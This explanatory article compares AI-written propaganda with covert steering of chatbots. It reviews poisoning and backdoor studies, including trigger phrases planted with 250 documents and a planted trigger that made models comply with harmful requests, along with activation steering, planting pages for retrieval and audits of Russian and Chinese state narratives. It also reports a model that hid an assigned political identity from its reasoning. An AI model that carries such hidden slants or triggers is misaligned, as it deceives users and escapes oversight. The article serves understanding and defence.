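# Covert steering of AI assistants compared with AI-generated propaganda as a tool of influence operations

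## Two ways to use AI for political influence

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. Governments run these operations against foreign publics and their own citizens, and parties, politicians and hired firms run them too. An operation can use AI in two ways. It can distribute generated propaganda, meaning posts, articles, images, video or private messages produced by a model. Or it can try to influence the answers of an assistant, meaning a general-purpose chatbot or AI search summary, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, that people consult for their own purposes. A steered assistant is one whose answers someone has deliberately tilted towards a political aim.

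Whether steering AI assistants would serve a campaign better than generating propaganda depends on three questions that public discussion often conflates: whether anyone can steer the assistants' answers, whether anyone is doing so, and whether steered answers change what people think. A laboratory demonstration addresses only the first question. A chatbot repeating a false claim does not by itself show that a campaign planted the claim or that a reader believed it.

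### The stages of an influence operation

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) defines influence operations as "covert or deceptive efforts" to influence a target audience. A campaign can meet this definition even if its message is true, for example by spreading accurate but carefully chosen facts through fake local accounts. It also doesn't have to persuade anyone. Some campaigns aim to stir up people who already agree, or to distract an audience from an awkward story.

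Researchers usually break an influence operation into stages. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists stages that run from studying the audience, through building accounts and producing content, to amplification and then changed minds or action. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides operations more finely, into ten stages, because stopping any one of them can disrupt at least part of the operation. Five stages are enough here: making content, distributing it, winning attention, changing minds, and avoiding exposure throughout.

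Goldstein and colleagues use the example of PeaceData, a fake news site that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2020. The agency registered domains and encrypted email addresses, opened accounts on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn, and invented editors with computer-generated faces. It copied articles from real news sites and hired freelance journalists, who did not know whom they were working for. It shared links in politically aligned Facebook groups and asked the freelancers to pass the articles on to their own followers. It also gave unwitting people administrative rights over its pages, so that part of the operation might survive a takedown. All this took a lot of work, and much of it left traces. The operation collapsed once the journalists looked more closely at their employer.

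Many campaigns fail earlier, because they don't attract attention. Nimmo and Hutchins call one common approach "post and pray". The Chinese operation Spamouflage posted large numbers of videos on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook, often without even a hashtag to help viewers find them.

### Where AI enters when it writes the propaganda

A language model takes over the first stage. Goldstein and colleagues worked out when this saves money. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *H* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *R* the number a person can review in an hour, *c* the cost of generating one draft, and *p* the share of drafts good enough to use. A human-written post costs *w/H*. A usable machine-written post costs (*c* + *w/R*)/*p*, since the campaign must generate and review an average of 1/*p* drafts for each usable one. If *c* is close to zero, the machine is cheaper whenever *R/H* is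 greater than 1/*p*. For instance, if one draft in five is usable, the model saves money when a reviewer can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

That condition was easy to meet in 2023 and is hardly a constraint now. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how readily models help with influence campaigns, current models write persuasive, platform-ready content in dozens of languages at marginal cost. A campaign doesn't need a provider's consent either. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) describes a pipeline built on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on ordinary hardware without a company monitoring their use.

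Varied text also helps a campaign avoid exposure, because investigators have often caught networks of fake accounts by the identical sentences they posted. This benefit may be partial, since the personas in *AI Propaganda factories* kept a style so consistent that the consistency itself could give them away. Hanhijärvi (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* that networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, mostly to strengthen tactics they already had. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, found many political uses of AI that were not deceptive but still aimed to shape how people saw politicians and events.

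An operation that uses a language model to write propaganda still has to find an audience. With a language model, PeaceData could have done without its freelancers, but it would still have needed accounts, invented editors and Facebook groups whose members were willing to read it. A steered assistant would both write the content and deliver it to people who had already chosen to use the assistant.

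### How an assistant arrives at an answer

Four things shape what an assistant tells a user, and each gives somebody a chance to tilt it.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next word repeatedly across a very large collection of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are close to random. After each one, the training process slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and the predictions improve over millions of sentences. The model learns statistical patterns rather than keeping a store of documents. Much of the text comes from public web pages, which OpenAI filters for spam and hate speech, among other things.

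Post-training then sets how the model behaves in conversation, such as what it refuses, how it handles a contested question, and how sure it sounds. Developers use far less material at this stage, including answers that human trainers write and, increasingly, examples that other models generate.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the assistant's operator places before the user's first message. It is ordinary text, so the operator can change it without retraining the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes one that opens every conversation in the company's Claude apps and, among other things, encourages the model to discuss topics factually and objectively. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models are meant to prioritize the company's rules, then those of developers who build on the model, then the user's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026)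 calls this the chain of command.

The last is retrieval, in which the assistant searches for pages and uses them to write its answer. A model's training stops at some date, so retrieval matters most for recent events, which are often the focus of political campaigns.

An AI assistant's answers also vary by chance. A sentence can usually continue in several plausible ways, and OpenAI explains that the same question may get different answers. One slanted reply is therefore weak evidence of steering, so an auditor has to ask the same question many times.

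### Steering from inside and from outside

Steering from inside means tilting answers through control of the model or the product. The owner can do it, or a member of staff, or a government with power over either. Steering from outside means placing material where the model will meet it, in training or in retrieval. The routes differ at each step:

| Step | From inside | From outside |
|---|---|---|
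| Pre-training | The owner selects and filters the text | A campaign publishes in bulk for web crawlers to collect |
| Post-training | Staff choose the model answers and the standards for judging them | A campaign plants slanted examples in data, or in a downloadable model, that the developer takes from others |
| System prompt | The operator, or an employee with access, edits the instructions | No ordinary route without a break-in |
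| Retrieval | The owner favours or blocks particular sources | A campaign writes pages to suit the assistant's search |

An insider's change can take very little effort, such as adding a sentence to a system prompt, and it can reach every user on any topic the insider picks. But becoming an insider is difficult, because few campaigns own a popular assistant or can give orders to a company that does.

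Anyone with a few websites can try to steer AI assistants from outside. Publishing material in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) will absorb or retrieve it is called LLM grooming. It resembles generative engine optimisation (GEO), the legitimate commercial practice of getting a client's content retrieved, cited or summarised by assistants. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, stresses that planting pages for retrieval works through the live web without changing the model, so a campaign need not wait for the next round of training. The method is less precise, however, because its pages compete with everyone else's, and they do best in a data void, a topic on which few reliable pages exist. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes the opposite case, a topic that the world's press had covered heavily. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked leading chatbots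 about the massacre in Bucha, every one except the Chinese model DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity.

AI-generated propaganda can also end up steering AI assistants. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that synthetic posts written for human readers can, in sufficient volume, carry a political skew into the web data on which developers train later models. Sadeghi describes a similar case that has already happened, in which chatbots repeated stories from fake American local newspaper sites that a Russian operation had built partly with AI. For such a campaign, steering may be a by-product of propaganda it would have published anyway, which makes the extra cost small and the intention hard to prove.

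### Where the idea came from

The idea that a language model might itself carry a hidden slant predates ChatGPT. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained models to favour a chosen point of view only when the input contained a chosen word, such as a person's name. They called the result "propaganda-as-a-service".

The method trains a model on two tasks at once. A news summariser, for example, must still produce faithful summaries, but when the trigger name appears, it is also trained to score well with a second model that rates each summary for, say, positive sentiment. This is possible because a news story has many acceptable summaries, some more favourable than others. In one test, with a summariser of 140 million parameters, the success rate for positive sentiment rose from 41.2% to 65.8% on articles containing the trigger and stayed at about 41% on the rest.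 The standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The method failed on some articles because they were too grim for any summary to be both coherent and positive.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov anticipated both methods. In what they called a platform attack, the adversary generates propaganda by running a slanted model and posting its output. In a supply-chain attack, the adversary slips the slant into data or models that other people use to build their own, so that the victims' systems produce slanted output. The supply-chain attack worked less well. Poisoning the victim's training data raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and the rate rose by only 3.6 points when the victim took an already slanted summariser and trained it further on clean data. They also proposed a way to detect the slant, but the defender needs a list of suspected names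 to test. They studied small, single-purpose models and left measuring readers' opinions to future user studies.

Goldstein and colleagues brought the subject to a policy audience in a January 2023 report, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The report grew out of an October 2021 workshop that OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and CSET held with 30 experts, and it is overwhelmingly about AI-generated propaganda. It describes four steps: someone builds a model, a propagandist gets access to it, the propagandist distributes the output, and the audience comes to believe it. The report mentions steering only in passing. Goldstein and colleagues write that propagandists would have more control over their own chatbots but "may be able to manipulate innocuous chatbots" too. Their examples are Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that became notorious for racist posts, and the work on spinning.

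Sadeghi, who covers foreign influence for NewsGuard, argues that what AI absorbs and repeats is now a greater threat than what it creates. Miller likewise describes AI as the target of propaganda rather than the tool. NewsGuard sells AI companies a product for screening out false claims, and this commercial interest is a reason to check the argument, though not to dismiss it.

### The claims on each side

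Steering a popular assistant appeals to a campaign first because the assistant already has millions of users, whereas Spamouflage had to find viewers and mostly failed. People who ask an assistant about a war or a candidate also want an answer, so they may be more receptive to it than someone who comes across a post in a social feed while looking for something else.

Chatbot answers can also carry authority. Sadeghi points to their polished, confident tone and notes that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted them to lend weight to claims with little other support. A reader who would distrust a stranger's post or a foreign broadcaster may still trust a familiar assistant. Whether that trust changes opinions has to be tested by experiment.

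An insider needs no fake accounts to steer an AI assistant, and so skips the stages at which platforms catch most operations. An outside campaign may not need fake people on Facebook either, but it still has to register domains, make its websites look like credible sources and replace them when someone blocks them.

Finally, conversations with assistants are private. With a chatbot answer, Sadeghi says, "There's no post to flag". This hinders investigators, though less than it might seem, because anyone can ask the same assistant the same question and publish the reply. Privacy also hampers the campaign, because someone seeding websites for an assistant to find cannot see who asked, what answer they got or what they made of it. The Internet Research Agency, by contrast, tracked the comments and responses its targets' posts received, according to the US Justice Department.

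Unlike propaganda in a feed, a steered assistant can influence users only when they raise the topic, which they may seldom do. An assistant with a vast audience is of little use to a campaign if nearly everyone is asking about recipes and spreadsheets. The problem is worse for outsiders who steer by planting pages, because planted pages are most likely to affect answers on subjects with little reliable coverage, and few people are likely to ask about those.

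Control of an AI assistant is hard to get because there are few insiders, and outsiders can influence an answer but not dictate it. Discovery would also hurt an owner whose product depends on trust. OpenAI has publicly promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity", and Anthropic publishes core versions of its system prompts. Secret steering is still possible despite such commitments, and Anthropic's published text covers only some chats with web search turned off. But the commitments would make it hard for a company that was caught to defend itself. A foreign campaign that works through disposable websites has no such reputation to lose. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites suspected of targeting AI models, keeps adding new domains.

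## Technical experiments on steering a model's answers

Researchers have steered models' answers at every point where somebody could intervene, from the training text to the search results. Most of them worked on small open models or simulated search engines, because outsiders cannot alter the data and servers behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Their experiments are good evidence that steering is possible, but weaker evidence of how much a campaign could change a commercial assistant's answers.

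### System prompts

Anyone with access to a model's system prompt can easily edit it, and doing so can change the model's political answers a great deal. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews studies that gave models political questionnaires and found that the answers depended more on the prompt than on the model. Bućan and colleagues found that the persona assigned in the system prompt determined the answer, regardless of the model.

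A campaign would rarely want a full persona, because an assistant that answered everything as a party loyalist would reveal the manipulation. Narrower changes are less reliable. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tried five prompting techniques on nine models across 24 political issues and changed some stances but left many unchanged. Changing the language of the question was particularly effective, which suggests that pre-training data strongly influences a model's stance. The study did not test role-playing or elaborate arguments, so an operator with full control of the system prompt might change more stances.

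In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model told to hide its assigned political identity never mentioned it in its written reasoning, but the identity still influenced its answers.

A bias introduced through the system prompt disappears when someone restores the old text. It also affects only one product, since other companies that build on the same model write their own instructions. Any employee with access to the prompt can read the instructions that produce the bias.

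### Fine-tuning and internal activations

Fine-tuning leaves no such text, because the owner trains a finished model further on chosen examples and the slant ends up in the parameters. The slant can therefore carry over into other products that use the model. *State media control influences large language models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *Nature* in May 2026, provides the best political evidence. In one of their six studies, they further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on news that the Chinese state had scripted. After 6,400 examples, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

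The training did not take much hardware. The model fits on a single A100, a graphics processor used in data centres, and the researchers reduced the computing needed with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They wanted to imitate the effect of state media on pre-training, but a model's owner could use the same procedure to steer its answers deliberately. Commercial models are much larger, but their owners already have the hardware to train them.

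An owner can also alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, without changing its parameters. Researchers call this activation steering. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes it as replacing an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a direction associated with the wanted behaviour and *α* is the strength of the change. To find *v*, researchers typically take the model's average activations on examples that show the behaviour and subtract the average on examples that do not. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used differences of this kind to shift models' political orientation in several languages.

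According to *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the effects of activation steering vary widely between behaviours and can be counterproductive. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that it matched or beat ordinary prompting for personality traits but did much worse in a category about public figures, which depends on knowledge. Steered text was also less coherent, scoring 49.3 against about 88 with prompting, and the models frequently lost track of what the user had asked. Anyone with access to a commercial model's activations could probably get its system prompt changed too, and would get better writing that way. Activation steering mainly appeals to a covert campaign because it leaves no incriminating instructions for a colleague to find.

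### A strong tilt or a subtle one

In activation steering, a single number, *α*, sets the trade-off between strength and subtlety. A larger *α* makes the answer more slanted but tends to damage it. Prompts and fine-tuning have no equivalent setting, but an owner who uses them faces a similar choice, because the more an answer favours one side, the more likely a reader is to notice.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a subtle bias in which a model adds caveats to one side's claims and not to the other's, or examines one side's ideas more sceptically. Each choice is defensible in a single answer, and the bias shows only when someone compares many answers to matched questions about left-wing and right-wing topics. But a single answer of this kind contains little that would change a firm opinion, so a campaign would probably need many conversations to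 achieve much.

Stronger steering attracts attention. In May 2025, for example, xAI had to acknowledge that a change to Grok had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. A campaign can reduce this risk by strongly steering answers about only one candidate or treaty. This leaves nearly all conversations unaffected, but it reaches only the people who ask about that subject.

### State media in the training data

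Outsiders have to steer a model through published text instead. Waight and colleagues studied governments that control their press, the largest publishers of political text, with China as the main case. They assembled 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

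They began by searching for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, an open training collection drawn from web crawls. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated text. At the threshold they chose, human coders judged at least 85% of the pairs to involve copying, either from each other or from a common source. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording entered the collection through other websites.

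Commercial developers do not disclose their training data, so the researchers next looked for traces of it in the models' output. They took 20-word phrases characteristic of state-coordinated media, gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words, and checked whether the models completed the phrases almost word for word. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The material was therefore probably in their training data, but the test cannot show how much of it was included or how it affected their answers.

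Waight and colleagues tested for that causal link with Llama 2, which suited the purpose because it had seen very little Chinese text. They trained separate copies of the model, each on one of three sets of documents: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and Chinese web text from which they had removed state-coordinated documents. All three sets made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The shift therefore came partly from Chinese-language text in general and partly from the scripting itself.

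When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. The training had the strongest effect in Chinese. It also affected answers in other languages, more so in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese, than in English.

This experiment provides causal evidence about one small model, and the researchers repeated it on the later Llama 3.1. It may exaggerate the effect in commercial training, because the state news came last in the models' training, and later text tends to have a stronger effect.

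If commercial models had absorbed a similar slant, they should speak better of China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to them in both languages and translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which was which. Nine research assistants chose GPT-3.5's Chinese-prompted answer as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance. With a language model as the judge, the gap widened in larger models:

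| Model | Chinese-prompted answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real people. The researchers took 822 prompts from a public log of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again leaned towards China when prompted in Chinese.

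These audits establish that the language of a question changes the answer, since the researchers varied nothing else. The role of state media is still an inference, because Chinese text written without state influence may also be more favorable to China, and post-training may work differently across languages.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured the government compared with the English answers. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. But the pattern largely held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. It mostly disappeared when the questions were about the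 United States or China instead, which makes it less likely that the models are just more polite in those countries' languages.

The models in these audits were already old when *Nature* published the paper. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the cross-country audit on current models and published the results on a companion website. The newer models completed state-media phrases far more often than the older ones, and all still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

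The cost of this route depends on what a campaign already owns. A government that runs a national press gets the influence as a by-product of publishing, and Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. State outlets also tend to keep their articles free to read, while some independent newspapers are suing to keep theirs out of training data.

An actor with no existing body of published text would have to publish an enormous amount. Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when an institution produces a great deal of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mainly in one country. These conditions suit a government addressing its own people much better than a foreign campaign aimed at English-speaking voters, because the campaign's text would compete with a large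 amount of other English text.

Controlling the developer appears to produce a larger slant. In the same team's tests, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. The comparison cannot separate the effects of training data from those of deliberate post-training.

### Planted triggers and planted beliefs

Another line of research suggests that an outsider may need far less text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

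Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, which would make larger models harder to poison. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads. The same pattern held for a trigger that switched a model's output from English to German, and for one planted during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger.

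The figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how many it would take to give a model a broad political tilt. A made-up trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so almost no other documents train the model to respond to it differently. A war or a candidate appears in a vast number of documents, which can weaken the effect of the planted ones. The planted documents' share of the training data may well matter for a political tilt, though Souly and colleagues did not test this. A secret trigger is also of little use for persuasion, because ordinary voters will never type it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided that problem by using a person's name as the trigger, but a well-known name also appears in many clean documents, which can again weaken the effect.

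Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, came closer to a political tilt by shifting models' answers without a trigger, so the change affected anyone who asked about the subject. Some of the poisoned documents favoured one product over another, such as one brand of printer. Others made false comparisons, such as claiming that California is larger than Texas. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, models of up to 7 billion parameters favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, even after post-training had turned them into chatbots.

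Planting a belief took far more text, however. Zhang and colleagues' models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million, more than 200 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The true gap may be smaller, because Zhang and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount that would work. They consider 0.1% practical, and estimate that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of one open training collection if 6.5% of the encyclopedia were maliciously edited. Filters would probably miss such text, since it reads like ordinary English. But the people running a campaign would still have to wait for a developer to collect the text and train a new model on it, without knowing whether either had happened. A preference between two printers is also much simpler to plant than a view of a war.

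### Planting pages for retrieval

Retrieval spares a campaign that wait. An assistant first decides whether to search at all. If it does, it turns the user's question into queries of its own, fetches pages, ranks them, and writes an answer from those near the top. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, breaks down the chance that an answer will cite a particular page:

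P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Each factor can be small. In one study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT did not search in 57.8% of runs. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, reports an analysis of a small set of ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant cited only 3.1% of the 3,554 pages it retrieved. If a search found a campaign's page half the time, the chance of a citation would be 0.422 × 0.5 × 0.031, or about seven in a thousand. These figures come from different samples, so the result is only a rough illustration. A page can also influence an answer that does not cite it, and a campaign can plant more than one page.

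Generative engine optimisation tries to improve these odds. Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice in *GEO* (2023) and reported that it could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. They rewrote one of the top five Google results for a query and gave all five to GPT-3.5. The best method, adding quotations, raised the rewritten page's share of the answer, weighted towards earlier passages, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Martinez points out that the model had already been given the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search would have found it.

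Later tests were less encouraging for would-be manipulators. C-SEO Bench, a benchmark that Martinez reviews, tested rewriting methods in several domains and found a significant benefit in only three of 54 combinations, none of them in question answering. Another benchmark, SAGEO Arena, included the search stage. In that test, rewriting the body of a page reduced its final citations by about 6% because the new version ranked lower in search. Across the studies, pages benefited most from closely matching the question and ranking high among the retrieved results. Martinez found no technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether assistants discover a page.

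The sources also change over time and differ between AI engines. When researchers repeated the same questions over 45 days, the overlap between one day's sources and another's was about 0.34 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a companion study that found extremely low overlap between the sources that four live AI engines cited for the same prompt. A campaign would therefore have to target each assistant separately and keep checking its results.

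Planting content looks much easier when the topic is a data void, such as a product that does not exist. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on Chinese state television in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications. He generated over ten fake articles about it, and within days two AI models ranked it highly.

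CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that researchers at Lasso Security used an ordinary-looking website to get a fabricated medical claim into AI answers, succeeding 98% of the time in some cases. Lasso is a security company with a commercial interest in such findings, and its best result does not reliably indicate the average success rate.

A campaign can also add text to a page that assistants already use. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches to write a long report. The agents often returned to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can contribute to. In a simulation, the researchers added a short recommendation to the search snippet from one such page. When an agent received the altered snippet, its report mentioned the promoted item 38% to 51%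 of the time. In a separate test on questions about medical supplements, altering one page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

These experiments mostly concerned products, restaurants and investments. A model's training data contains little that would contradict a restaurant tip, but it usually includes a great deal about a major war or a national leader. The researchers also could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research tools, because that would have required planting false content on the live web.

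In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models with web search 280 questions about American and Japanese politics, without planting any content. About 30% of the citations were to sites where anyone can publish after registering, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs. The parties' official websites accounted for 60–65% of citations in Japan but only 25–45% in the United States, which leaves American answers more exposed to planted content. However, the answers followed the easily planted sources less closely than other sources, so counting citations overstates a campaign's influence.

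Standard safeguards do little against planted pages. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested three of them on 247 queries and found that they reduced the success rate of planted misinformation by at most 5.7% in relative terms. These safeguards look for content that breaks safety policies, but the planted pages read like ordinary information. A filter built to counter planted misinformation achieved a relative reduction of 47.6%. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov could block their own attack by excluding all user-generated pages, but this made the agents' reports worse.

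According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. Enforcing them is difficult when the planted text is a single comment on a legitimate page. Once someone finds the comment, deleting it keeps it out of future searches, but a slant in a model's parameters can remain until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

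## Audits of what deployed assistants say

In an audit, researchers put prepared questions to the assistants people use and sort, or "code", the answers into categories. An audit tests the whole commercial product, including the search engine, filters and system prompt, which outsiders cannot reproduce in a laboratory. Audits published between March 2025 and November 2026 found that assistants cited or repeated foreign state propaganda in anywhere from 5% to about 70% of answers. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted.

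### Citing, repeating and endorsing

An assistant can cite a propaganda site without accepting its claim, repeat the claim while attributing it to somebody, or state it as fact. One model may do all three in different answers to the same question. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which tracks disinformation online, commissioned a test of Mistral Large, a French company's model, for its paper *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The testers asked the model eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that, according to GDI, Russia had not captured. In some answers, Mistral found no evidence of a capture. In others, it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a warning, or stated it as fact.

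The test covered 128 answers on contested or false claims from Mistral and another 128 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5:

| | Claude | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Presented it as true, out of all 128 answers | about 20% | about 34% |

The last row is the product of the first and third. A journalist could accurately report that Claude repeated Kremlin-aligned claims in 70% of its answers, or that it endorsed them in 20%. Both figures overstate what an ordinary user would encounter, because GDI chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press hardly covers.

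Counting links is quicker than judging text, but it misses some of a source's influence. Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations, so the testers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used. Links also matter only to users who open them, and according to GDI, 60% of searches end without a click. Siskind (2026), in *AI-Amplified Narratives*, worries that people who do click may land on something more extreme than the answer. For instance, ChatGPT said Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to pages that gave 70% and 81%.

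Siskind's study for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute, counted the links in AI assistants' answers. In October and November 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, each ending with the instruction "Cite your sources." State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers, but this figure depends heavily on which outlets FDD's own experts chose to list. Al Jazeera, which gets most of its money from the Qatari government, appeared 52% of the time. The list also includes the *South China Morning Post* and the text of the Chinese constitution. The narrower figure for Russia is more informative. The Pravda network and the state news agency TASS appeared in answers to 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine.

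Auditors who read the text still have to decide how to score mixed answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard. NPR coded an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the false claim at the start, analysed it accurately in the body, and reached the right conclusion. It called an answer that did only some of this "muddled" and counted it as a type of failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

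NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims 30.9% of the time and gave no answer 10.6% of the time. NewsGuard adds these together into a "fail rate" of 41.5%, although a chatbot that declines to answer does not repeat the false claim.

### Wording, language and version

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, measured how the wording of a question affects how often AI assistants cite sources that ISD attributes to the Russian state. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes 300 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They covered five topics related to the war in Ukraine, in five languages, with a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" version of each question. Overall, 18% of the answers cited such a source, for example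 the broadcaster RT or a site tied to Russian intelligence. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones.

In the malicious questions, the researchers asked for the propaganda outright. In one, they posed as a journalist and asked for a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. A user who asks for that has probably made up their mind, so the 11% for neutral questions is a better indicator of a campaign's chance of reaching undecided people.

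NewsGuard used a similar mix of prompts in a 2024 audit: a neutral prompt, a leading prompt that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign actor" prompt intended to generate disinformation. The malign actor prompt tests whether an assistant will write propaganda on request, so averaging its results with the others produces a poor measure of what an unsuspecting user would read.

Language made little difference in ISD's test, which used English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 9 to 12 of the 60 answers in each language. But Russian state media do not dominate the news in any of these languages, and audits in Russian have produced very different results.

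How auditors connect to a model can affect their results more than which brand of model they test. Many researchers use the API, which lets a program send thousands of questions automatically. FDD's researchers typed their questions into the ordinary chat pages, then repeated some through the API, where the models cited the Pravda network at about 20% of the rate on the chat pages. Siskind could not explain the gap. The products also changed during the six-week study, as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT and Claude began attributing some answers to "general knowledge" instead of citing sources.

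### The Pravda network

Most of the debate over whether a campaign is steering assistants from outside concerns the Pravda network (Russian for "truth"). According to EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, the French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name "Portal Kombat". Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* reports that Viginum identified the network's manager as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

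The network writes almost nothing itself. It republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on sites that look independent, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and had about 150 sites in early 2025. Decode39, a news site, more recently reported nearly 300 sites. Pulse Z cites an ISD study that found a peak of 23,000 articles a day, up from about 6,000 a day in 2024.

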